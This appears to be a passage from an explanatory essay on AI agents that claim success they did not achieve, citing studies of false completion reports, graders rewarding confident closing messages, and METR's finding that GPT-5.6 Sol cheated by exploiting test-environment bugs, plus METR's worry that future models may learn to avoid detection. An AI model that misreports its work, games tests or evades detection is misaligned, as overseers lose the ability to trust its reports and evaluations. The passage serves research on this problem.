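*Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) comes closer to separating the two explanations, because it tests models that have already seen an action fail. Across 3,600 responses from six models, 22.8 per cent contained an unsupported claim of success. A plain instruction to be transparent lowered this to 9.3 per cent, and a structured format for reporting evidence to 0.8 per cent. The format would probably not have helped so much if the models had been unable to recognise the failures.

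Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward the appearance of finished work. A grader that sees only the final report can't tell whether an agent did the work or only said it did, and may give a lower score to an agent that admits to a gap. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* finds that automated judges take confident closing messages as evidence of success. Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI blamed o3's false claims about its own actions on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful, and that it trained the model on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, and 93.6 per cent of their incomplete reviews were misleading.

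Another possible explanation is that the training tasks were so easy that models always did what they reported, so the reward never distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it, and the difference appeared only when the work became tedious. Smyth and colleagues also cite studies in which training on short tasks led agents to stop early with time left. They did not test any of these causes themselves.

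### When a measurement counts cheating as success

Researchers who measure what a model can do face the same difficulty. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in 50% of attempts. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids.

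| How METR treats detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The model and its attempts are the same in each row. The estimate grows more than twentyfold when METR counts every passed test as a solved task, however the model passed it. Discarding attempts leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the middle estimate is very uncertain. According to the technology news site The Decoder, only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more. METR considers none of the three figures robust, and judges from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model is not far ahead of its rivals.

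The lowest figure also depends on how well METR can detect cheating, since any cheating it missed would count as success. METR adds that it might become *more* worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A clean result is weaker evidence when detection is poor, as with the valve program's inspections. If an inspection catches 90 per cent of faults, a clean result cuts a doubt of 0.01 to 0.001, but if it catches only 10 per cent, the doubt falls only to 0.009.
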